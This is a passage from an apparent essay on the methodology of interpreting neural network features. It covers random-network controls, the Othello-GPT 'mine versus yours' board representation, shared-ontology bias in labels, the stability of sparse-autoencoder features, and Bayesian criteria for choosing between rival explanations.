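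The number of bits in a description depends on the language. Goodman's speakers, who grew up with "grue", would find "green" the longer description. The usual reply is that the shortest descriptions in two languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a dictionary between them. That amount is small relative to a long theory, but it can exceed the entire length of a neuron's label, which is much shorter than any dictionary.

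English is also a poor measure of what is simple for a network. A typical neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and responds when the total is high enough. If earlier units detect rabbits, Tuesdays and copyright symbols, a neuron needs only three positive weights to respond to any of them, although "rabbits, Tuesdays or copyright symbols" sounds absurd as a label. "Exactly one of x and y" is a much tidier phrase, but no single neuron of this kind can compute it directly from x and y. A preference for short English labels would be better justified if somebody showed that what is easy to say is usually also easy to compute.

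Sometimes simplicity can't choose at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose lead author also led the XOR study, gives a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if either copy is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

One way to find out which units produce the output is to remove some and see what still works. When either A or B is held at zero, the other gives the right output every time. Three explanations fit this result: A produces the output, B produces it, or both do.

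A rule that prefers the smallest explanation leaves a tie between A and B. Swapping the two units' names leaves the network unchanged, so no other preference can break the tie unless it treats them differently. Interventions can refute both single-unit explanations. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 likewise refutes the explanation that uses only A. The explanation that passes every test includes both units, so the rule that prefers the smallest explanation excludes it.

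Defenders of simplicity can answer that they never meant it to replace experiments. A sensible researcher would use it last, to choose among explanations that fit the results of every available intervention, and in this example only one does. The paper largely agrees, treating simplicity as a legitimate assumption that researchers should declare. It also warns that, while it is obvious here which interventions distinguish the two paths, nobody knows in advance which ones will in a large network.

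### The same tests on random networks

If the assumptions guarantee a plausible label whatever the network is like, then a plausible label is no evidence about the network. We can test for this by applying the whole method to a network that has learned nothing. The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found apparently significant activity because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction.

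In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran such a control on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to nearly 7 billion weights. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the trained models and to copies with random weights, had Llama 3.1 write labels for 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels by fuzzing. Features from the random copies often scored about as well as those from the trained models, particularly in the larger models.

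The scores did fall to about chance in one case. In that version, the researchers gave a token a new random starting vector each time it occurred, so that "rabbit" no longer looked the same to the network from one sentence to the next. This suggests where the good labels came from. In the other random networks, every "rabbit" starts from the same vector, and random layers do not erase the difference between it and "bus". If the starting values are a mixture Dz of a few active items z, plus some noise ε, then multiplying them by any matrix W gives:

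W(Dz + ε) = (WD)z + Wε

The result is still a mixture of the same few items, so an autoencoder can find them. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that more realistic random layers also preserve this structure and may strengthen it. They do not establish how much of the effect this explains.

A label such as "the word 'rabbit'" can correctly describe what activates a feature in a random network, and the scoring is still a valid test of that claim. But it doesn't follow that the network learned to track rabbits or does anything with the information, since a random network's predictions are useless.

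There are several replies. Heap and colleagues themselves say that autoencoders may well capture more in trained models than in random ones, and that their result concerns average scores. They found a difference by measuring how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the spread is:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

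The spread of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 if the feature activates only on "rabbit", and 1 if it activates equally on "rabbit" and "hare". In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features there are more abstract, while in random models features continued to activate on only one or a few tokens. A high-scoring label for an abstract feature in a late layer is therefore better evidence of learning than an equally high-scoring label for a single word.

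Other results also favour trained networks. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study in which explanation scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer networks, and another in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. A forum post, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers think the result is valid but that the scoring method partly explains it.

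#### Random parts in the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the language model unchanged and randomises part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature activates, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. In one version, the decoder directions started at random and had to stay close to where they started, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The labels for this version scored almost as well as those for a fully trained autoencoder.

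That leaves more room for learning than it may seem. If r is the random starting direction, the final direction can be

d = 0.8r + 0.6v

where v is any direction at right angles to r. The cosine between d and v is 0.6, while two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of around 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn, and the labels describe when a feature activates, which depends on the encoder. It is not so surprising that they remained accurate. When the researchers froze the encoder at random instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

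The result is more damaging to claims about what the features are for. The autoencoders with nearly fixed directions also did about as well as fully trained ones when the researchers used features to edit facts, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says people speak there. Success at such edits would normally count as evidence that the autoencoder had found the model's own units. The researchers say they are criticizing how people evaluate autoencoders, not judging autoencoders themselves. Small differences in such evaluations are also hard to interpret. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard set of tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them.

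#### How to use a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to B randomised copies of a network and counts the copies, k, that do at least as well as the real one. The p-value is:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised copies, the p-value can be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of BERT, but they did not significantly beat probes on 100 randomised copies in any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on the randomised copies. The paper cautions that the other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already present in the words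 themselves, so the test measures what the trained layers add.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, compares each feature with a synthetic copy that has similar correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the task. Of the 512 most active features in a layer of the smallest Pythia model, 129 were sufficiently better than their copies at predicting whether film reviews were positive. Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations. This goes too far, because a feature for rabbits should fail a test about film reviews even if it is useful to the model.

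The control has to match the claim. Someone who claims only that a unit activates on the word "rabbit" doesn't need to compare it with units in a random network, because the claim could be true there too. But to claim that the network learned to recognise rabbits, they should check how often units in randomised copies of the network get labels that score as high. If a third of them do, the score is weak evidence of learning, and the claim has to rest on evidence from interventions. This comparison doesn't help to choose between "rabbits" and "rabbit stages", because those two labels would also score the same as each other in the random networks.

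## Checking whether the network uses the explainer's concepts

An explainer writes a label, a simulator reads it, and a person judges whether it sounds right. All three learned what words mean from much the same body of human writing, so they tend to favor the same labels and overlook the same ones. Shared-ontology bias is the resulting tendency to describe a network in the explainer's categories, whether or not the network uses them.

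### Judges who learned from the same texts

This bias mainly limits what gets tested. The only candidate labels are those the explainer generates, and an agent varies only the parts of a text that it predicts will matter. The bias can't change a neuron's activations, so it doesn't make a bad prediction match them. When people approve a label that a language model also rates highly, their approval seems like independent support, but much of it may come from the same habits of description.

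Suppose that three judges each approve a correct label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. One approval multiplies the odds that the label is correct by 4. If the judges make their mistakes independently, three approvals multiply the odds by 4³ = 64, and a label that started at even odds is now about 98% likely to be correct. But suppose that half the time all three respond alike because they rely on the same association, and that they judge independently the other half. Three approvals then multiply the odds by only:

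(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³) = 0.656 / 0.104 ≈ 6.3

The label is now about 86% likely to be correct, and the three judges provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones. Adding more judges of this kind doesn't help. If ten of them all approve, the factor drops to 4.5, because ten independent judges would rarely all agree, so unanimous approval suggests that the judges are responding alike.

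A language model trained on human writing may well have learned human categories too, which would make the bias less harmful. The bias is more harmful when a network has learned from something other than prose. The best-studied example is a network that learned a board game from lists of moves.

### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to continue records of these games. The network received only lists of the squares played, with no board, colours or rules.

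After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves.

#### Black and white

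Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, had error rates of at least 20% in every layer. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer and can combine activations in more complicated ways, had error rates as low as 1.7%. On an untrained network, their error rate was about 25%. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so linearly.

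They also adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output showed that a disc had changed colour, and the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. The interpretation in terms of black and white discs had therefore predicted well, outperformed a control and passed a causal test, which is more than most explanations of neurons do.

#### Mine and yours

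In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes neurons that seemed to change meaning on alternate moves. On odd-numbered moves, neuron 1393 in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2, and on even-numbered moves to the reverse. Black moves on odd turns, so "an opponent's disc on D1 and one of the current player's own on E2" describes both cases.

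*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) tested this idea on the whole board. Its linear probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. The last column below gives the average number of errors (legal moves missed or illegal moves added) in the network's predictions after an intervention on one disc. Without an intervention, the average was 2.72 when the predictions were judged against the altered board.

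| Reading | Probe | Best accuracy | Errors after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | linear | 75.0% | – |
| black, white, empty | nonlinear | 98.7% | 0.12 |
| mine, yours, empty | linear | 99.6% | 0.10 |

A little algebra shows how a linear probe could succeed with one pair of words and fail with the other. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour c, which is 1 for black and −1 for white, is then:

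c = m × t

Suppose the activations contain m and t separately. A linear probe classifies a disc as black only when a weighted sum am + bt + k is above zero. For black discs, the sum must be positive both when m and t are 1 and when they are −1. Those two sums add up to 2k, so k must be positive. For white discs, the sum must be negative in the two remaining cases, which also add up to 2k, so k must be negative. Since k can't be both, no linear probe can classify all the discs correctly. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, and Nanda guessed that the original one worked this way. The linear probe for colour could still tell occupied squares from empty ones, which probably accounts for much of its 75% accuracy.

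The two successful readings differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, and their interventions worked about equally well. The stronger evidence for "mine" and "yours" was that this reading needed much simpler tools. A powerful probe may compute the answer itself from other information in the activations, while a linear probe can do little computation of its own. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc by adding a single direction to the activations in each layer, without repeated adjustments.

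Other parts of the network also fitted the new reading. Some of the components that gather information from earlier moves attended only to every other move, which meant only one player's moves. The rules of the game are another reason to expect this reading. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that deciding whether a move is legal requires knowing which discs are yours and which are your opponent's, and that the network has to predict moves for both sides.

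#### Was the reading in black and white false?

The claim was true about what information the activations contain, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" into a colour and back. Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues. But the results do overturn the conclusion that the network has no simple linear representation of the board, at least when the board is described from the current player's side.

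However, "a black disc on F5" would be a false label for a single direction in this network. If the label were correct, the direction's value would stay the same for as long as the disc on F5 stayed black. Instead, the value changes sign with every move, because the disc belongs alternately to the player about to move and to the opponent. A few games would have been enough to refute the label, but someone first had to think of describing discs relative to the player about to move.

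"Black" and "mine" are about equally short, so a preference for brief English labels would not have helped choose between them. The network's later layers begin by taking weighted sums, so they can use "mine" directly but would need extra computation to recover "black".

Knowing what later layers can use directly doesn't always determine how to describe a neuron. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. It could be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder". If every later layer uses the squared distance, that is some reason to choose the second description, but it isn't clear what else the choice would depend on.

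#### Later readings of the same network

The reading in terms of "mine" and "yours" uses 192 separate directions, one for each of the three states of each square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found a more compact description. They learned one vector rₛ for each square s and one vector f꜀ for each state c, along with a fixed rule for turning the activations into a table of numbers B. The score for state c on square s is:

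rₛᵀ B f꜀

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Interventions based on it also worked, and the researchers could calculate the earlier linear directions from it, so it is consistent with the reading in terms of "mine" and "yours". It also shows that the directions for different squares are built from shared parts, which a list of 192 labels would not show.

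Even "the board" may be partly the explainer's category. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onward, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. It may use shortcuts late in the game, when most of the remaining squares are legal moves. Changing the board representation still changed the network's predictions, so any shortcuts had not entirely replaced the board.

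*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) argues that training directly rewards the network for tracking a square only when it affects which moves are legal next. It predicts that the network will represent the other squares less well, other things being equal. A person looking at the board sees all the discs equally clearly, whether or not they matter for the next move.

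Networks trained on different games may also differ. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports an earlier finding by Vafa and colleagues that a network trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another, although both openings led to the same board. Explaining that network in terms of "the current position" would attribute to it a category that it did not apply consistently.

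### Concepts without words

"Mine" and "yours" are ordinary English words, so in the Othello case people only had to think of using them. It may be harder to explain a network whose categories have no name in any language. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

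Freiesleben's evidence that networks use human concepts includes transfer learning, in which what a network learned on one task helps it with another. As evidence against this, he cites research on image networks that rely on fine textures, which predict the right category but which people don't use. His definition also allows a concept to become human over time, as "smartphone" did. A label that fails today could therefore succeed later if people learned the category it was missing.

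Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts, and that we should deliberately coin new words for the ones we need to discuss. A useful new word would be general enough to use in many situations but precise enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they added words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied.

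These examples show that people can teach a model new words for familiar ideas such as length and variety. Learning a word for a concept that only the model has is harder. In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to describe what such trained words meant. Some answers contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that affect a model's behaviour in much the same way as the new word but seem unrelated to human readers. So when one language model writes explanations and another reads them, a label could work for both models and still mislead the person relying on it.

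Chalmers considers whole propositions as well as single concepts. He proposes a "thought log" that would list an AI system's beliefs, goals and similar states. Lewis suggested writing entries about Karl in Karl's language or in ours. Chalmers points out that some of a system's propositions may not be expressible in either, so we may need new notation to capture them, perhaps imperfectly.

When English has no word for a unit's category, the label's score depends on how close the nearest familiar concept comes. If nothing is close, the score will be low, and the researcher will at least know that something is missing. If a familiar concept covers most of the same texts, the label may score quite well, and nobody may look further. The second outcome seems more dangerous, because a researcher can't tell from a score of 0.8 that the remaining errors follow a rule.

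### How alien could a network's concepts be?

Davidson thought there was a limit to how different someone's concepts could be from ours. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* argues against the idea that people could organise the world in ways nobody else could translate. Suppose someone claims that certain creatures have such a language. For their language to count as an account of the world, most of what they say would have to be true. Davidson argued that we understand what it is for a sentence in another language to be true only through being able to say, in our own words, when it is true. If we can't translate any of what the creatures say, we have no basis for calling it true, or even for calling it a language.

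He also considered languages we can translate only in part. An interpreter has to rely on a large background of agreement to locate a difference in concepts. Even then, she can often describe the same evidence as a difference in belief or in concepts, and nothing forces her to choose between them.

The argument is hard to apply to a single unit, because a unit has no language and makes no statements that could be true or false. A researcher can also show that a unit matters without translating it, by removing it and measuring how much worse the network's predictions become. If a network relied on a thousand such units that nobody could describe, Davidson might refuse to call their contents concepts, but people still would not understand how the network works.

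Thomas Nagel raised a more general objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Some people can never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem, but those theories are still true. Other beings could presumably understand things that we never could, just as we understand things that those people can't. If so, our inability to express something reflects our own limits and gives us no reason to deny that there is something to express.

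Davidson's conclusion is more persuasive against complete strangeness than against local gaps, which matter most for explaining neurons. His conclusion also fits well with coining new words. If we can say when a unit is active and what its activity does, we can usually name the category and learn to use the name. But a definition in existing words may be too long to be practical. Someone without the word "mine", for example, would have to say "black when black is to move, or white when white is to move" every time. This category is translatable in Davidson's sense, but someone who thinks only in colours can easily miss it.

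### Reasons to expect shared concepts

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis added a further constraint on interpretation. Any collection of things, however arbitrary, shares some property, but Lewis held that a few properties are perfectly natural, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. Other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined from these. The more natural a property is, the more eligible it is to be what a word or thought is about.

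"Green" is therefore a better candidate meaning than "grue", even if both fit everything a speaker has ever said. Lewis took this difference to be objective, so it would not depend on which words the speaker or interpreter grew up with. The difference also gives him a reason to reject Putnam's cats-and-cherries interpretation, since the property Putnam assigns to "cat" is much less natural than being a cat.

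Naturalness is more helpful in breaking a tie between labels than in choosing which labels to test. In the case of the Othello network, a disc's colour seems at least as natural a property as belonging to whoever moves next, which changes even when the disc doesn't. Someone who chose the more natural property first would probably have chosen "black", as people did, but the facts about use favour "mine". Lewis could avoid this mistake because he weighed naturalness against how well an interpretation fits those facts.

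In 2021, the AI researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis, a related claim that researchers can test. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure capture nearly everything about them that matters at a distance. The hypothesis is that most of the world can be summarised in this way, that human concepts are largely such summaries, and that many kinds of mind or machine will learn roughly the same ones. If this is true, an explainer's categories are a good starting point even for a network that was not trained on human writing.

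There is some evidence that different models learn similar representations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and found that the features they learned for the board were highly similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as language models and image models become more capable, they increasingly represent the same things as similar. The alignment they measured was still only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1.

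Agreement between models is also a little like agreement among the three judges. The Othello models all learned from the same kind of game records, so their similarity may reflect the records as much as the game. Two networks can also share a concept that people lack, so their agreement is better evidence that a category is useful than that its English label is right.

#### When a list of features is unique

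In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) explain why systems that describe things efficiently might converge. They imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until that person wants to describe a tree on its own, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful across many scenes. The researchers suggest that a similar need for efficient description may help explain why nearly all human languages have words for rivers, knees and the sky.

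Their theorem makes this precise. Suppose that a network's activations on a text x are exactly

f(x) = Az(x)

where A is a list of M directions and z(x) gives the amount of each, with at most K amounts above zero. Suppose also that every set of K features occurs together in a wide enough variety of amounts. Then any rival list that describes all the activations exactly, with no more directions and no more active at once, is the same list in a different order. A rival with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once. (The theorem also requires that no small group of directions is nearly redundant.)

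The theorem provides the kind of identifiability that the XOR networks lacked, but it depends on strong assumptions. It does not show that real activations have the form it assumes, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. If two features always occur together, the assumption about variety fails and nothing in the activations can separate them, just as no text can separate two labels with the same extension.

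The researchers therefore tested some of the theory's predictions on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. If the theory is right, an autoencoder with too few features should find the most common features, and larger autoencoders should keep them. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For a standard statistical method that looks for the directions of greatest variation, the shared portion was at most 15%.

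### Features that change between training runs

Earlier results were less encouraging. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only their random starting values. They matched the features of the two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of 131,000 features were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Even when they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

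Features that appeared in only one autoencoder had lower explanation scores on average, but many still scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 in detection. Its closest match in the other autoencoder had an unrelated explanation. A feature can therefore have a high-scoring explanation and still not appear in another training run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken as a complete list of what the network uses.

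The network may still have features of its own, because it was the same in every run and only the tool for examining it changed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features change between runs. Many features appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost no other run, and relatively few were in between.

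Removing a given number of stable features harmed the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable features activate less often. The explanations also differed in wording. "Substring" appeared in 39% of explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" was much more common for stable features. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their explanations alone with an accuracy of 0.88.

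Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space from one run to the next, so they weren't simply noise. Features can differ between runs and still cover the same space. For example, a direction that lies equally between three perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with each. Someone using a threshold of 0.7 would call it a new feature, although it lies entirely within the space spanned by those three. If the network uses only the space as a whole, there may be no fact about which set of directions in it is correct.

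These results conflict less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues predict that autoencoders will agree about common features and disagree more about rare ones, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger autoencoders, which have room for many rare features. The figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the models, layers and matching rules differ. Before arguing about a feature's label, it makes sense to check whether the feature reappears in autoencoders with other starting points. If it does, there is more reason to think it reflects something in the network, but the label could still be wrong. For example, every run could find the direction for "mine" on F5, and an explainer could label it "black" each time.

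### Looking beyond the explainer's vocabulary

#### Explainers from different model families

A researcher can ask models from several companies for more than one label each for the same unit. Comparing the labels' predictions is better than comparing their wording, since two labels can sound different and still cover the same texts. Any text on which the predictions differ is a new one to test. The main benefit of using several explainers is probably the greater chance that one of them will propose the right label.

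Agreement between explainers is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. Researchers could measure how often explainers make the same mistake by testing them on units or functions whose rules are known, such as those in FIND. The result could replace the assumption, in the example of the three judges, that they respond alike half the time.

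#### Predictors that don't use words

A researcher can also train a small model to predict a unit's activations directly from the texts, without an English label, and test it on new texts. Suppose its predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with the activations, while predictions from the best label have a correlation of 0.6. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation each set of predictions accounts for, after rescaling. The small model accounts for 81% and the label for 36%, so the label captures about 44% of what is known to be predictable. If both had scored 0.6, the label's low score would be weaker evidence against its concept, since the unit might just be hard to predict.

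The small model must be much simpler than the network, or it could copy the network's computation and reach a correlation of 1 without revealing anything about the label. The Othello study in effect made this kind of comparison with its two probes for colour. The gap between them suggested that the network contained the information but that "black" and "white" were an indirect way to describe it.

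*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to predict a neuron's activation from a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. People still choose the vocabulary for these questions, so vocabularies can be compared by fitting one tree with questions about black and white and another with questions about "mine" and "yours". For neuron 1393, a tree that uses colours has to split on whose turn it is and then needs a different branch for each case, while a tree that uses "mine" and "yours" needs only one branch. If one vocabulary consistently gives smaller trees that are equally accurate on new games, it is probably closer to the one the network uses.

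#### Patterns in the errors

Even a high-scoring label leaves some activation unexplained. If aₜ is the activation on token t and sₜ is the prediction from the label, the remainder is:

eₜ = aₜ − (α + βsₜ)

where α and β are the constants that make the predictions fit best. If the label is right apart from minor disturbances, these remainders should look much the same whatever else is true of the text. A clear pattern in them suggests that the label is missing something or uses the wrong concept.

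Suppose someone had labelled neuron 1393 "white on D1 and black on E2". The label would work on odd-numbered moves and fail on even-numbered ones, so its overall score would look like that of a fairly noisy neuron. Sorting the errors by move number would show that they were systematic. A researcher studying a language model could sort a label's errors by position in the sentence, type of document, preceding word or the activations of other units. With enough variables, some pattern will turn up by chance, so the researcher has to check any pattern on texts not used to find it.

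People would also choose most of these variables, which reintroduces the bias. One remedy is to have a program take the texts with the largest errors and group them by the network's other activations before anyone reads them. If a group recurs in new texts but nobody can say what its members have in common, the researcher can give it a provisional name, list typical examples and near misses, and test whether other people can learn to recognize new members.

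## Deciding whether one explanation has won

A researcher can always look for another rival explanation, but to use a label she must stop at some point and decide. How much evidence she needs depends on what the label claims, which rivals she has considered and what she assumes.

### What makes evidence decisive

Evidence is decisive for an explanation if the results are likely when that explanation is right and unlikely when any of its listed rivals is right. Let D be the results, A the stated assumptions, E the explanation, and R₁, R₂ and so on its rivals. D is decisive for E if, for every rival Rᵢ:

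P(D | E, A) / P(D | Rᵢ, A) ≥ c

The researcher chooses c before she runs the tests. It should be higher if E seemed implausible to begin with, or if a mistake would do a lot of harm.

This definition compares E only with rivals that someone has proposed. Every label on the list could be wrong, and one would still win. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting the residual risk, which is the average error of the best explanation on the list. If the winning label's predictions correlate at only 0.2 with the activations, winning is weak evidence that the label is correct. The paper also treats a short list of candidates as an assumption that researchers should declare.

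Testing on fewer texts cannot break an exact tie between labels. A label that is right about every text in a long list is also right about every text in a shorter list taken from it, so removing texts rules out none of the tied labels and may allow more to fit.

In practice, the judgement goes in this order:

1. Say whether the label is a claim about activation, trigger, effect or content.
2. List the rivals, including "something not on this list".
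3. State the assumptions, such as the prior odds and how reliable the simulator is.
4. Find texts or interventions on which the rivals disagree, and write down what each one predicts.
5. Run the tests, using a metric that penalises labels for being too broad or too narrow, and group together any results that could go wrong for the same reason.
6. Update the odds, then check that the leading label predicts well and beats a control.
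7. Report every rival that remains, and which texts, tasks and models the result covers.

Someone who writes down the predictions only after seeing the results can usually find a way to make a favourite label fit them.

### A worked case

Suppose a unit has two candidate labels, "the word 'stop'" and "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'". A researcher gives the first label, which is simpler, prior odds of 4 to 1.

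She starts with fifty sentences that contain "don't stop". Both labels predict a strong activation on all of them, so each success multiplies the odds by 1, and after fifty successes the odds are still 4 to 1.

She then writes eight sentences that contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't". The simpler label predicts an activation on each, and the rival predicts none. Assume that the simulator is 90% reliable, so that each result favours the correct label with a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one with a probability of 0.1. One result then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 in favour of whichever label it supports. If seven results favour the rival, one favours the simpler label, and their errors are independent, the combined factor is:

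9⁷ / 9 = 9⁶ = 531,441

Dividing by the prior odds of 4 leaves the rival ahead by about 133,000 to 1.

But the number of results matters less than how independent their errors are. Suppose all eight sentences share the template "The … stop was empty", filled with "bus", "tram" and so on. If the simulator misreads one, it will probably misread the rest. If she counts them as a single result, the factor is only 9 and the odds are 9 to 4, which makes the rival about 69% likely.

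The shared template also makes "stop" a noun in all eight sentences, so the label "the verb 'stop'" predicts no activation on any of them, just as the rival does. The results count against "the word 'stop'", but they don't favor the rival over "the verb 'stop'". A sentence like "We stop at noon" would help separate those two labels.

Even with eight varied sentences, odds of 133,000 to 1 are too confident. Suppose there is a 1% chance of some fault, such as recording the wrong unit, that would make the results look as they would if the rival were right. The results are then at least 1% as likely under the simpler label as under the rival, so the factor favoring the rival can't exceed 100 and its final odds can't exceed 25 to 1. More sentences would not raise that limit, but rerunning the experiment with separately written code might.

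When two rival explanations apply to exactly the same texts, as "the years 2000 to 2003" and the label about Clinton and Bush do, every text gives a Bayes factor of 1, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole group of tied explanations in such cases.

### How much simplicity should count

The prior odds made little difference in the worked case because the evidence was so strong. When the evidence is tied, they alone decide which explanation wins, so the result can depend on what "simpler" means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. These can rank labels differently. "Justice" is simpler than "red, blue or green" by the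 first measure, because it mentions one thing instead of three. The colour label is simpler by the third, because a very short program can find three colour words but no short program can recognise every text about justice.

They also define what it is for an explanation to be hard to vary, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

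log P(D | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is its complexity. In other words, any edit that improves the fit costs more in complexity than it gains.

For the two "stop" labels, prior odds of 4 to 1 mean that the rival is 2 bits more complex. Changing "the word 'stop'" to the rival improves the fit by log₂ 531,441 ≈ 19 bits, which more than justifies the added complexity. Adding an exception to the rival for the one sentence it got wrong would improve the fit by log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits, only enough to pick one item out of nine. Any exception that singles out a particular English sentence will take more bits than that to state, so the researcher should attribute the odd result to error.

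*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) instead proposes setting a minimum accuracy and choosing the least complex explanation that reaches it. If the minimum is 80% of the eight sentences, "the word 'stop'" fails with one correct prediction, and the rival passes with seven. If the minimum is 100%, only the version with the contrived exception passes. The rule is easy to apply, but the user's choice of minimum can determine which explanation wins, so the minimum belongs among the stated assumptions.

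### What two 2026 proposals would require

#### Disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state their identification assumptions at the outset, as econometrics papers customarily do when they claim a causal effect. These assumptions are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support the claim. They say a good score shows that an explanation is consistent with the results, but not that the proposed mechanism caused them.

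They propose five requirements:

- The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
- If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
- A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons to believe each one.
- For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how much the conclusions depend on it, or say what finding would count against it.
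- The authors discuss how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

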